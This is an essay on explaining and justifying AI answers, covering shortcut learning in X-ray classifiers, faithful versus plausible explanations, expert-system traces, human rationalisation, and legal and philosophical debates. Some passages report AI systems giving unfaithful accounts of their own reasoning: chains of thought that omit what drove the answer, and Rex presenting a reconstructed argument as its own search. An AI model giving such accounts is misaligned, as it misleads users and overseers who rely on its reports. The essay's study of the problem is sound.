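# Explaining and justifying the answers of AI systems

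## Explanation, justification and rationalisation

People who rely on an AI system often want to know why it gave its answer, as when a doctor asks why a program flagged an X-ray or a bank customer asks why one turned down a loan. Computer scientists have worked on such questions since the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied rules collected from specialists. The work revived under the name "explainable AI" when DARPA, the American defence research agency, called in 2016 for systems that people could understand and trust (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, 2026).

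Someone who asks why an AI system gave an answer may want to know what produced it, or why anyone should accept it. An explanation describes what actually produced an answer or decision. A justification gives reasons to think the answer is correct, or the decision acceptable, whatever produced it. A rationalisation presents a reason as the cause of an answer when it was not. Usage varies, but the distinction between explanation and justification is common. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, takes a justification to show why a decision is good, but not necessarily how it was reached.

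The distinction would matter less if people could look inside AI systems. Many are black boxes, either because their inner workings are too complex to interpret or because their owners keep them hidden. A language model is an unusual black box because it can reply fluently when someone asks why it gave an answer. It produces that reply the same way it produces everything else, by continuing the text piece by piece, as developers trained it to do. Many language models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. The model processes this text as it continues writing, so the chain can affect the answer, but it need not. Researchers have measured cases in which the answer depended on something the chain never mentioned.

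### An X-ray with a marker in the corner

In an invented example, a hospital uses a program that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Its developers trained it on images from this hospital, which has many pneumonia patients, and from another that has few. Technicians at this hospital place a small metal marker on the patient. The marker appears in the corner of the image, and the program's output has come to depend on it. One morning the program outputs "pneumonia".

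"The program answered 'pneumonia' because of the marker in the corner" explains the output. "The patient does have pneumonia, because a laboratory culture confirmed it" justifies it. "The program answered 'pneumonia' because of the shadow in the left lung" rationalises it.

The shadow cited in the rationalisation may be real. A radiologist who says "there is a shadow in the left lung, which fits pneumonia" gives a fair but partial justification. The rationalisation is faulty because the shadow did not lead the program to its answer.

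The elements of this story come from real research. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels were attached to 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the images by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the two collections combined. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A network the researchers trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites, and heat maps highlighted the metal token in the corner.

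That network identified hospitals, not diseases, so the token's role in pneumonia predictions is inferred. The researchers did show experimentally that pneumonia networks exploit differences between hospitals. They assembled training groups with the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the score rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from the third. That pattern is hard to explain unless the network was recognising hospitals. It did not need the token to do so, since most regions of an image were enough to identify its hospital.

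Newer systems also use shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model for text and images that relied heavily on a concept labelled "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, when asked to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) edited normal X-rays to add a single disease and found that four diagnostic models changed their scores for other diseases too. That result is somewhat harder to interpret because the editing tool often enlarged the heart without being instructed to.

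Showing that an output depended on a marker requires care. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied the attention heads of an image network, components that give some patches of the image more weight than others. In 62% of 200 X-rays, one head concentrated on the text stamped in the corner. They disabled that head in a version of the network trained for diagnosis. The diagnosis changed on 4.9% of the images where the head had concentrated on the text, and on 5.2% of the rest. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information. That may be right, but the results are equally consistent with the diagnoses never having depended on the text.

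An answer can have an explanation, a justification or a rationalisation without the other two. If a healthy patient is X-rayed on the same scanner and the marker again causes the program to output "pneumonia", the answer has an explanation but no justification. If a patient's culture is positive but nobody has examined the program, the answer has a justification but no explanation. If the hospital receives a report of a faint shadow when the patient is healthy and the lungs are clear, it has only a rationalisation. An explanation can also contribute to a justification, as when the program responds to signs of infection in the lung. That explanation only partly justifies the answer because, as Zech and colleagues point out, X-ray findings are necessary but not sufficient for diagnosing pneumonia, which also requires clinical signs.

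The marker does provide some evidence of pneumonia. On the figures above, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times higher for a Mount Sinai image than for an NIH one. But about two thirds of the Mount Sinai images had no pneumonia label. The doctor wanted to know which of the hospital's patients had pneumonia, and a marker they all share cannot show that.

Each sentence needs different evidence. To test the one about the marker, an engineer can paint over the marker and run the program again. The altered image is a counterfactual, an input changed to see whether the output changes too. Feature attribution addresses the same question by dividing the program's score among its inputs. With a language model, a researcher can use the hint test, which plants a clue in the question and checks whether the model's output says so when the model follows the clue. These methods don't show whether the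 patient is ill, so the doctor still needs the culture. In some fields a system can supply a certificate, extra output that lets anyone check the answer without trusting the system.

### Faithful and plausible

A hospital can end up with the sentence about the shadow without anyone there lying, for example if it adds a second program that writes a short comment on each verdict. The comment is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method constructs after the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe such an arrangement, in which developers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote. Because radiologists write about shadows and not about metal markers, the generator will do the same. Anyone who later wants to trace the comment about the shadow will need a provenance record, which lists the data, system and version behind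 each intermediate result.

Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with the difference between a faithful explanation, which correctly describes what the answer depended on, and a plausible one, which convinces people. The marker sentence is faithful but rather implausible to a radiologist, who might well conclude that the explanation tool had broken. The shadow sentence is plausible but unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst of all. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing account of how the model arrived at it. The judge relies on the account, and legal consequences follow.

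An explanation can help people make better decisions without showing how a model reached its output, so its usefulness does not establish that it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment about a tool that is meant to highlight the words in a text that a model relied on. The tool instead highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to what the model relied on.

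They also argue that people cannot recognise a faithful explanation by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An exception is a researcher who deliberately builds a model around a known shortcut, and so knows what a faithful explanation must mention. But the argument holds for ordinary models, so a company that adjusts its explanations until doctors approve of them is selecting for plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), by the same two researchers, calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because an interpretation can convince people even when the model is wrong or the interpretation is unfaithful.

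A faithful explanation is also different from a good argument. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu, who defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes the model's decision-making, and warns against confusing this with the correct argument for solving the task. If a model gives a foolish answer because it reasoned badly, the explanation should describe that bad reasoning.

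Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what a large network computes, so a critic can always find some input for which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask researchers to measure how faithful methods are on different models and inputs, instead of proving that they are not perfectly faithful.

### Correct answers and acceptable decisions

Justifications can be epistemic or normative. An epistemic justification supports the claim that an answer is correct, as a positive culture does for a diagnosis of pneumonia. A normative justification supports the claim that a decision is acceptable. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the culture is back may have a good normative justification, even if the patient turns out not to have pneumonia, since waiting could be dangerous and the drug is fairly safe. Conversely, a bank might predict correctly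 that people in a certain street will default and still have no acceptable ground for refusing a careful borrower who lives there.

Tajouri and colleagues work mainly with the normative kind. In one of their examples, a bank tells an applicant that her income is below the threshold for safe repayment. The explanation may be accurate, but she can still ask why the threshold is set there, and the bank then has to appeal to something like a policy on responsible lending. They allow a justification to cite a norm that played no role in the system's design, so long as the outcome complies with it. On their account a justification aims at the recipient's acceptance, which is risky because people can accept bad reasons. They try to limit this risk by requiring reasons that a reasonable person could endorse even when the outcome goes against her.

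They also recognise that an organisation could abuse this latitude. Their example is a company that automatically rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says that it hires locally to support the community. If its real motive is to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants, the company has given what Tajouri and colleagues call a strategic justification. This justification is also a rationalisation, because the company presents supporting the community as its reason for the policy.

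The example turns on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is the reason that moved an agent to act. A normative reason counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anybody. A radiologist who writes "pneumonia" because she wants to clear her tray before lunch has a poor motivating reason, while the shadow on the film remains a good normative reason for what she wrote. Donald Davidson, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, and still not have done it for that reason. (Confusingly, Davidson's word for an explanation by the agent's real reason is "rationalization", nearly the opposite of the ordinary sense.)

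It is doubtful that an X-ray classifier has motivating reasons. Miller reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two meanings of "why?", which are "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. An explanation requires only a "how come" answer, and the marker provides one for why the program answered "pneumonia".

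Philosophers of science make a similar distinction about claims. Hans Reichenbach, in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), separated the context of discovery, which covers how a scientist came upon a claim, from the context of justification, which covers the grounds for accepting it. The stock example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said in 1890 that the ring structure of benzene had come to him in a reverie about a snake biting its own tail. Some historians doubt the story, but the case for the ring structure doesn't depend on it. Part of the evidence is that replacing any one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms with the same substitute always gives the same compound, as it should if the six positions are equivalent. Some writers similarly hold that a good reason is enough to justify an AI system's answer, however the system arrived at it.

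### The limits of a perfect trace

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were a test of whether a system whose every step is open to inspection would avoid these problems and both explain and justify its answers. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, which used several hundred if-then rules to advise on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. When MYCIN asked a question, the user could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After a conclusion, the user could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. As an account of what produced the answer, this trace was about as faithful as one could wish.

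While building a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, William Clancey found that the system's explanations left out the reasons behind the rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) he discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The trace shows that the rule applied because the patient was, say, seven. The reason for the rule, which does not appear in the trace, is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently stain the teeth. A student who knows only the rule cannot tell when to break it, for instance when an infection threatens the child's life and stained teeth matter much less. Another rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism. The age condition had no medical role in the inference. It was there to stop MYCIN from asking about the drinking habits of children,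 but a reader of the trace could not know that.

William Swartout, in a paper on his system XPLAIN (1983), argued that the justification for a program's steps is lost when the program is written. Someone who writes a dosage program knows why each step belongs there but writes down only the step. XPLAIN therefore generated the program from a model of causes in the body and a set of general principles of treatment, and kept a record of the derivation. Swartout tested it on an adviser for digitalis, a heart drug. If a user asked why the adviser needed the level of calcium in the blood, it could reply that high calcium, like digitalis, makes the heart more prone to fire spontaneously, which can lead to a fatal rhythm, so the dose should be reduced when calcium is high. This justifies the step, and because XPLAIN had derived the step from those principles, it also explains why the step was in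 the program. XPLAIN's makers supplied the principles and the system did not justify them, so the physiology behind them still needed justification.

A trace can also fail to tell people anything they can use. Miller does not count merely displaying a causal chain as explaining, since most people could not interpret it. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, give the example of a refused loan. "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" is true, but it helps the applicant about as much as "because I said so" helps a child who wants another sweet.

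In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992), Michael Wick and William Thompson argued that an engineer debugging an expert system needs an explanation that closely follows its reasoning, but an ordinary user does not. They observed that human experts seldom replay their search when someone asks about a conclusion. Experts construct a new argument from the data to the result, leaving out the dead ends and sometimes adding considerations that occurred to them only afterwards. Wick and Thompson designed their system, Rex, to do the same. An expert system diagnosed faults in concrete dams and passed its findings and conclusion to a separate program, which used its own knowledge to build an argument connecting them.

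Rex produced a justification, possibly a better one than any trace. But it presented this justification in the first person, as a search that the system had carried out, and a user who took this literally would have received a rationalisation.

### People rationalise too

Wick and Thompson modelled their system on human experts, and language models learn to give reasons from text that people wrote. So it matters how reliably people report the causes of their own choices. Besold and Uckelman remark in passing that many people are good at constructing rationalisations after the fact, and psychologists have found evidence of this.

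Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. From left to right, the pairs drew 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, so position made a large difference. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it could have affected their choice. In other experiments, Nisbett and Wilson found that people's accounts of what had influenced them resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. They concluded that people often use a general theory to work out a likely reason, and report that.

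In a 2014 critical review, Ben Newell and David Shanks question this reading of the stocking study. They suggest that shoppers compared the pairs one after another and that position influenced their choices through those comparisons. A shopper who said she had liked the knit might then have been right about the immediate cause of her choice and unaware only that position had influenced her preference.

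In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had never made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% even when every later expression of suspicion was counted. The rest mostly gave reasons, and some praised a detail, such as earrings, that belonged to the face they had rejected.

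A reason of that last sort cannot have caused the choice. The experiment doesn't show how often people are wrong about choices that nobody has tampered with. But when raters compared participants' reports after a switch with their reports about genuine choices, the two sets were about equally specific, emotional and confident.

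## When a good reason is enough and when the real cause must be known

People often cannot report what caused their own choices, yet hospitals and courts rely on their judgement. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can likewise trust an AI system nobody can explain, so long as it is reliable and somebody can justify what it does. The argument is strong for answers that someone can check against the facts, but weaker for decisions with more than one acceptable outcome, because a capable writer can usually find a respectable reason for any of them.

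### The case for trusting what nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues build on the distinction between motivating and normative reasons. They say that someone who asks for an explanation expects a motivating reason, which post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to provide. In their example, a bank's model refuses a loan to a man called Steve. The post-hoc method builds a much simpler formula that also refuses Steve, and presents that formula's weights, for instance on his income or debts, as the explanation. But the bank's model never used the formula. The method would produce different weights for another applicant, Stacey, because each simple formula matches the model only near one applicant. In a 2022 talk, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute summarised in *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic compared such explanations to that of a court clerk who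 says a judge denied a prisoner parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt.

This part of the argument is slightly hasty. Different weights do not prove that either account is a rationalisation, because a complex model may actually respond mainly to income in Steve's case and to debt in Stacey's.

Babic and colleagues argue that a post-hoc account also fails as a normative reason, because fitting a formula to a model's outputs is a technical exercise that does not track moral considerations. They favour models simple enough for people to read, but doubt that such models can handle images, text or health records. They conclude that motivating reasons are unavailable for models too complex to read. Normative reasons are still available, because people can work them out from the decision and its circumstances without looking inside the model.

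Babic and colleagues argue that trust does not require understanding. Scientists do not fully know how paracetamol relieves pain, but patients take it because it has passed trials and they trust the regulators and doctors who endorse it. Understanding does not guarantee trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating donated organs that weighs all the right factors but also reduces a patient's likelihood of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who read the rule would trust it less.

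Babic and colleagues give a longer example of the justification they would ask for in place of an explanation. Tom needs a kidney, and a model has placed him low in the queue. To justify his place, a hospital would discuss how badly he needs the organ, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he and the other patients could expect from it. It might also hold that race and religion must never count, whatever the consequences. Suppose the queue has 100 patients, of whom fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The model gives the white patients the first fifty places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify that ranking.

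Babic and colleagues do consider one defence, that the hospital drew lots. A neutral procedure might justify an unequal result, and they think a lottery could be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, though ordinarily not for organs. But this defence works only if the hospital really drew lots. The odds against a fair lottery producing that exact division are about 10^29 to one, so Tom would be entitled to ask for proof. They allow a justification to appeal to the outcome, to the process behind it, or to both. Whenever it appeals to the process, somebody has to know what the process was, so part of the justification is an explanation.

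### The appeal judge and the bribe

Babic and colleagues draw their main analogy from American courts. An appeal judge who reviews a trial judge's decision normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are legally sound. She may suspect that the trial judge favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor, but her job is to assess the reasons he gave, whatever his real motives. Babic and colleagues suggest that if the law doesn't need to know judges' motives, it doesn't need to know how models work internally either.

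In a footnote, they concede that evidence of a bribe would matter. They call this an extreme exception, but it is hard to limit it to extreme cases. If a bribed judge wrote an excellent opinion that an honest judge could have signed, and only normative reasons counted, the decision would stand. The bribe matters because an honest judge might also have decided the case the other way, and the bribe determined a choice that was the judge's job to make.

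Babic and colleagues could reply that a bribe is a defect in the process, which their account lets people consider. They could add that courts rightly presume honesty until someone produces evidence against it. But the first reply makes the real cause of a decision relevant again. The second suits judges better than models, because judges swear oaths, step aside when they have an interest in a case, and go to prison for taking bribes. Few comparable safeguards stop an X-ray program from depending on a metal marker, and its answers look no different when it does.

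Transparency does not guarantee trust, but in the red sports car example, reading the rule is how people find out that they should distrust it. If a black box contained the same penalty, the queue would look ordinary, because few patients drive red sports cars. An auditor who compared results by age, sex and race would probably never think to compare them by car.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

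American judges have had to decide whether an institution may defend a decision with a reason it did not rely on at the time. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was considering successive plans to reorganise a company that owned water, gas and electricity suppliers, the company's managers bought some of its preferred shares. The Commission approved a plan that converted everyone else's preferred shares into shares of the new company, but made the managers surrender theirs for the purchase price plus 4% interest. It found no dishonesty, but relied on what it took to be an established judge-made rule against such purchases by people in positions of trust.

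The Supreme Court found that judges had established no such rule. The Commission then argued instead that its long experience of reorganisations warranted strict treatment of managers. The Court accepted that the Commission had broad powers to protect investors and might have acted on that ground, but it refused to uphold the order because the Commission had not done so.

The same opinion kept a different rule for lower courts, under which an appeal court affirms a right result reached for a wrong reason. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that the Supreme Court also upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated. So for courts, American law is even more lenient than the analogy with the appeal judge requires. The Court treated agencies differently because an appeal court can settle a question of law itself, which makes sending the case back a waste of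 time, but cannot make a policy judgement that Congress entrusted to an agency. If the agency has not made that judgement, no one with the authority to make it has done so.

*Chenery* concerns the grounds on record rather than private motives, and a critic could call it a formality. Justice Black, dissenting, said that the Commission could simply change the form of its decision. The Commission reconsidered and, as Justice Murphy wrote when the case returned in 1947, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time the Court upheld the order. The Commission had now made the judgement itself, in terms that later companies could hold it to.

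In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court examined whether the government's stated reason for a decision was the real one. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the record showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the evidence before Ross could support adding the question, but the Court still sent the matter back because it concluded that the stated reason was contrived.

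Babic and colleagues could answer that these are rules for agencies exercising powers delegated by a legislature, and that even there, courts look into motives only on strong evidence of bad faith. They could also say that a model has no motives to hide. But the organisation using the model does, like the company that said it hired locally to support the community. The point about delegation also applies here, because the public entrusts the allocation of kidneys to hospitals and transplant authorities, not to a software supplier. If a hospital follows a ranking it doesn't understand and writes its reasons only after Tom complains, nobody the public entrusted with the choice has made it.

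Tom either has pneumonia or he does not, and a laboratory culture is good evidence no matter who thinks of ordering it or when. A reason found afterwards can therefore fully support a factual answer, such as a diagnosis, but it may not justify a decision that called for somebody's judgement.

### Bias, repair and the next case

Causes also matter for finding discrimination, as Babic and colleagues' own example shows. A hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. White patients may be sicker, in which case the criterion still justifies the hospital's decisions. But the hospital may instead be failing to recognise sickness in Black patients, and then the criterion may no longer justify them.

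One reply is that people can investigate this without examining how the model works. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports the philosopher Maya Krishnan's view that the pattern of outcomes is enough to identify bias, and that developers can correct it in models they cannot explain. In the flu case, a researcher could compare the hospital's ratings with later diagnoses, and a higher rate of missed illness among Black patients would mostly settle whether the ratings were biased. This works well if the hospital has recorded patients' race and can establish who was ill, but less well for a trait nobody recorded or for one person who wants to know what happened in her case.

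Individual reasons can even conceal bias. Suppose an employer rejects one applicant with four years' experience because the job needs five, and hires another with four because of an excellent reference. Each decision looks fine alone. But if the employer gives the first kind of reason mostly to women and the second mostly to men, looking at each reason separately hides the pattern. Defenders of justification can ask the employer to keep a record of all its reasons and audit them for consistency, which would expose some of these cases.

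To repair a system, engineers may need to know the real cause of its errors. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. The cause of that error is easy to guess. When engineers can't guess the cause, he argues, finding it should allow more targeted fixes. He admits that this may be partly wishful, since even engineers who know the cause often have little choice but to retrain the model on different data. Someone who doubts the need for explanation can therefore recommend repeated testing and retraining, which will work for the failures that testers find.

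Trials give patients a good enough reason to take an ordinary dose of paracetamol, even if they don't know how it works. But a doctor treating an overdose benefits from a partial explanation of what the drug does. An overdose harms the liver because the body turns some of the drug into a toxic substance and runs out of the compound that neutralises it. The standard antidote works by restoring that compound.

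The last difficulty is predicting how the program will do on the next case. A positive culture justifies today's diagnosis of pneumonia but is little evidence of whether the program will be right tomorrow. Babic and colleagues address this by requiring reliability as well as justifiability, but reliability always depends on conditions. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on two unequal hospitals did well on new images from those hospitals and much worse on images from a third. Its track record at the first two would have looked excellent, but someone who knew that it was exploiting differences between hospitals could have predicted the drop before anyone collected the third hospital's images.

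### What a person needs in order to object

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) takes the perspective of the person affected by a decision. She quotes Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs after a complex, proprietary model scored their performance. Bax asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure that nobody could explain to them.

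Vredenburgh bases her answer on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to present one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes and unfairness. She argues that this interest gives people a right to explanation in hierarchical institutions they cannot realistically avoid. Those who run these institutions have power over other people and may know rules that those people don't.

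To challenge a decision or help shape a rule, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it, which she calls a normative explanation. To plan, they need to know what generally brings about the result the rule rewards, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. She doesn't ask for the full causal history of each decision. Her account also explains why a bare fact is often not enough. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father with legal training and would not know what to make of the score.

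She thinks people usually don't need to know the motives behind a decision. The Australian government used an algorithm that spread a person's yearly income evenly over fortnights and compared the result with the benefits paid. Somebody who had earned everything in one busy summer could see from the rule why it had produced a false debt, without knowing what any official had been thinking.

Babic and colleagues say that people subject to automated decisions have a right to a justification, not an explanation. This is close to Vredenburgh's position, since her normative explanation is largely a justification. But it has to cite the rule the institution actually applied, not a better one invented after the complaint. The remaining disagreement is technical. Vredenburgh expects that simplified models can recover the general rules of a neural network with little effort, while Babic and colleagues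 deny that such approximations reveal how the network works. If they are right, her argument is stricter than she intends. She also holds that false explanations are useless or harmful, so an institution could honour the right to explanation only by keeping some systems out of these decisions.

*No right to an explanation* argues that this right does not exist in most cases or for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. Regardless, the law requires lenders in the European Union and the United States to give applicants some reasons.

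Buijsman looks for a way around the dispute. Like Babic and colleagues, he draws on the philosopher Scott Robbins, who argued in 2019 that the decision needs explaining, not the system that makes it. Babic and colleagues take this as support for giving normative reasons. Buijsman takes it as a reason to design the AI system's role so that a person can explain the decision without mentioning the system. He describes a program for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that suggests hypotheses and further tests but does not diagnose, so a doctor can explain the diagnosis by citing the test results. At a health insurer, a program pays claims that score highly enough, and an employee examines the rest without AI assistance and can explain any rejection to the claimant.

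These designs do more to make the final decision explainable than the steps before it. In a breast-screening arrangement that Buijsman also recommends, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and the clinic recalls a woman if either flags her scan. If only the AI system flagged it, the clinic can explain her eventual diagnosis but not why it called her back. Similarly, the insurer's customers might wonder why some claims always go to an employee and take longer.

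Buijsman also argues that accuracy is not enough when people make the final decision. In one study he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their first answer when its advice differed. In a study of 181 recruiters, those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

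He infers that explanations would help people decide when to rely on a system, but his evidence is weak. In experiments, counterfactuals and lists of important features have made little or no difference. In a few studies, people did better with accounts designed to make the system's answer easier to check. Those accounts served as justifications, so the results support Babic and colleagues' view at least as much as his.

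### How much a fluent reason is worth

Babic and colleagues want people rather than software to write justifications, because they think that choosing between moral principles is a human task. Many organisations will be tempted to let a language model write them. The resulting text may give a reader little evidence of whether the answer is right, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It gives a fluent reason with 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, so 760 of the 940 answers with fluent reasons are right, or about 81%. A reader who knew the model's record should already have been 80% confident, so the reason adds about one percentage point. Now suppose the reader can run a check, such as a calculation by another method, that 95% of right answers pass and only 10% of wrong ones do. Of the 780 answers that pass, 760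 are right, or about 97%.

| What the reader learns | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the answer | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| It has a fluent reason | 760 | 180 | about 81% |
| It has no fluent reason | 40 | 20 | about 67% |
| It passes the check | 760 | 20 | about 97% |
| It fails the check | 40 | 180 | about 18% |

The same calculation can be done with odds. The odds that an answer is right start at 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how often it accompanies right answers divided by how often it accompanies wrong ones. The fluent reason has a ratio of 0.95/0.90, which raises the odds only to about 4.2 to 1, while the check has a ratio of 0.95/0.10, which raises them to 38 to 1. A more eloquent model does not improve the fluent reason's ratio if it is equally eloquent when it is wrong.

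A reader who knows the subject can check an answer by looking for mistakes in the reason given for it, because a reason for a wrong answer often has to contain a false statement or a bad inference. Suppose that an expert reviews the reasons for 760 right answers and 180 wrong ones, and rejects 60% of the reasons for wrong answers and, by mistake, 5% of those for right ones. Then 722 right answers and 72 wrong ones remain, and the chance that a remaining answer is right is about 91%.

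### Choosing which account to give

Someone who must substantiate an AI system's output can work through these steps in order:

1. Write down what the recipient will do with the account. She may want to accept one answer, contest a decision, repair the system or use it somewhere new.
2. If she needs only to accept a factual answer, look for evidence that bears on the answer directly, such as a culture, a recalculation or a proof. If this is strong, no explanation is necessary.
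3. If nobody can check individual answers, use the system's record on similar cases. If the population, the equipment or the surroundings will change, find out what the outputs depend on as well.
4. If the output decides how an institution treats someone, have the people responsible adopt a rule and state their reasons for it beforehand. Then test whether the system follows that rule. The person affected needs the justification, and the institution needs enough of an explanation to know that the justification applies.
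5. If there are signs of a hidden cause, such as an unexplained difference between groups or reasons that shift from case to case, investigate what produced the decisions. A better-written reason is no remedy.
6. If the use calls for an explanation and nobody can produce a faithful one, choose a simpler model, give the system a smaller role, or have a person make the decision afresh.

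## Explaining the output of a scoring model

Banks often decide on loans with a model that turns one row of a table, with entries such as an applicant's income, debts and past defaults, into a score. A bank that expects to explain these scores has to choose between a model simple enough to read and a black box explained by a post-hoc method. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that lenders often prefer simple models anyway, because their staff find them easier to work with.

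A readable model can be very short. Tajouri and colleagues give this one as an example:

score = 0.5 × recent defaults − 0.3 × credit history − 0.2 × income

A high score means a high risk, and the bank refuses anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. An applicant who has the formula and her own row of the table can work out why the bank refused her and what would have changed the result. This explanation is faithful because it is the same calculation that produced her score.

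### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the black box, and argues that any such model must be wrong somewhere. If the imitation were perfect, the bank could use it instead of the black box. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of applicants, nobody can be sure that a particular applicant isn't among the other 10%.

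A model that closely imitates another model's output may still rely on different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of its scores, found that race carried weight in the model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. A linear imitation could give weight to race only because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

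Rudin's argument doesn't apply to every post-hoc method. A statement like "The model would have approved you with $1,000 less debt" doesn't imitate the model, and anyone with access to the model can check whether it is true. Rudin has other objections to such statements, discussed below.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, nearly three in four forms will contain an error. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well, and her team won a prize with one.

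Rudin suggests that an accurate model that people can read may exist because a limited set of past cases rarely singles out one best model. Researchers call the models that fit almost equally well the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of a crime. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a readable model. This is a hypothesis, and a bank can test it for its own customers only by trying to build such a model.

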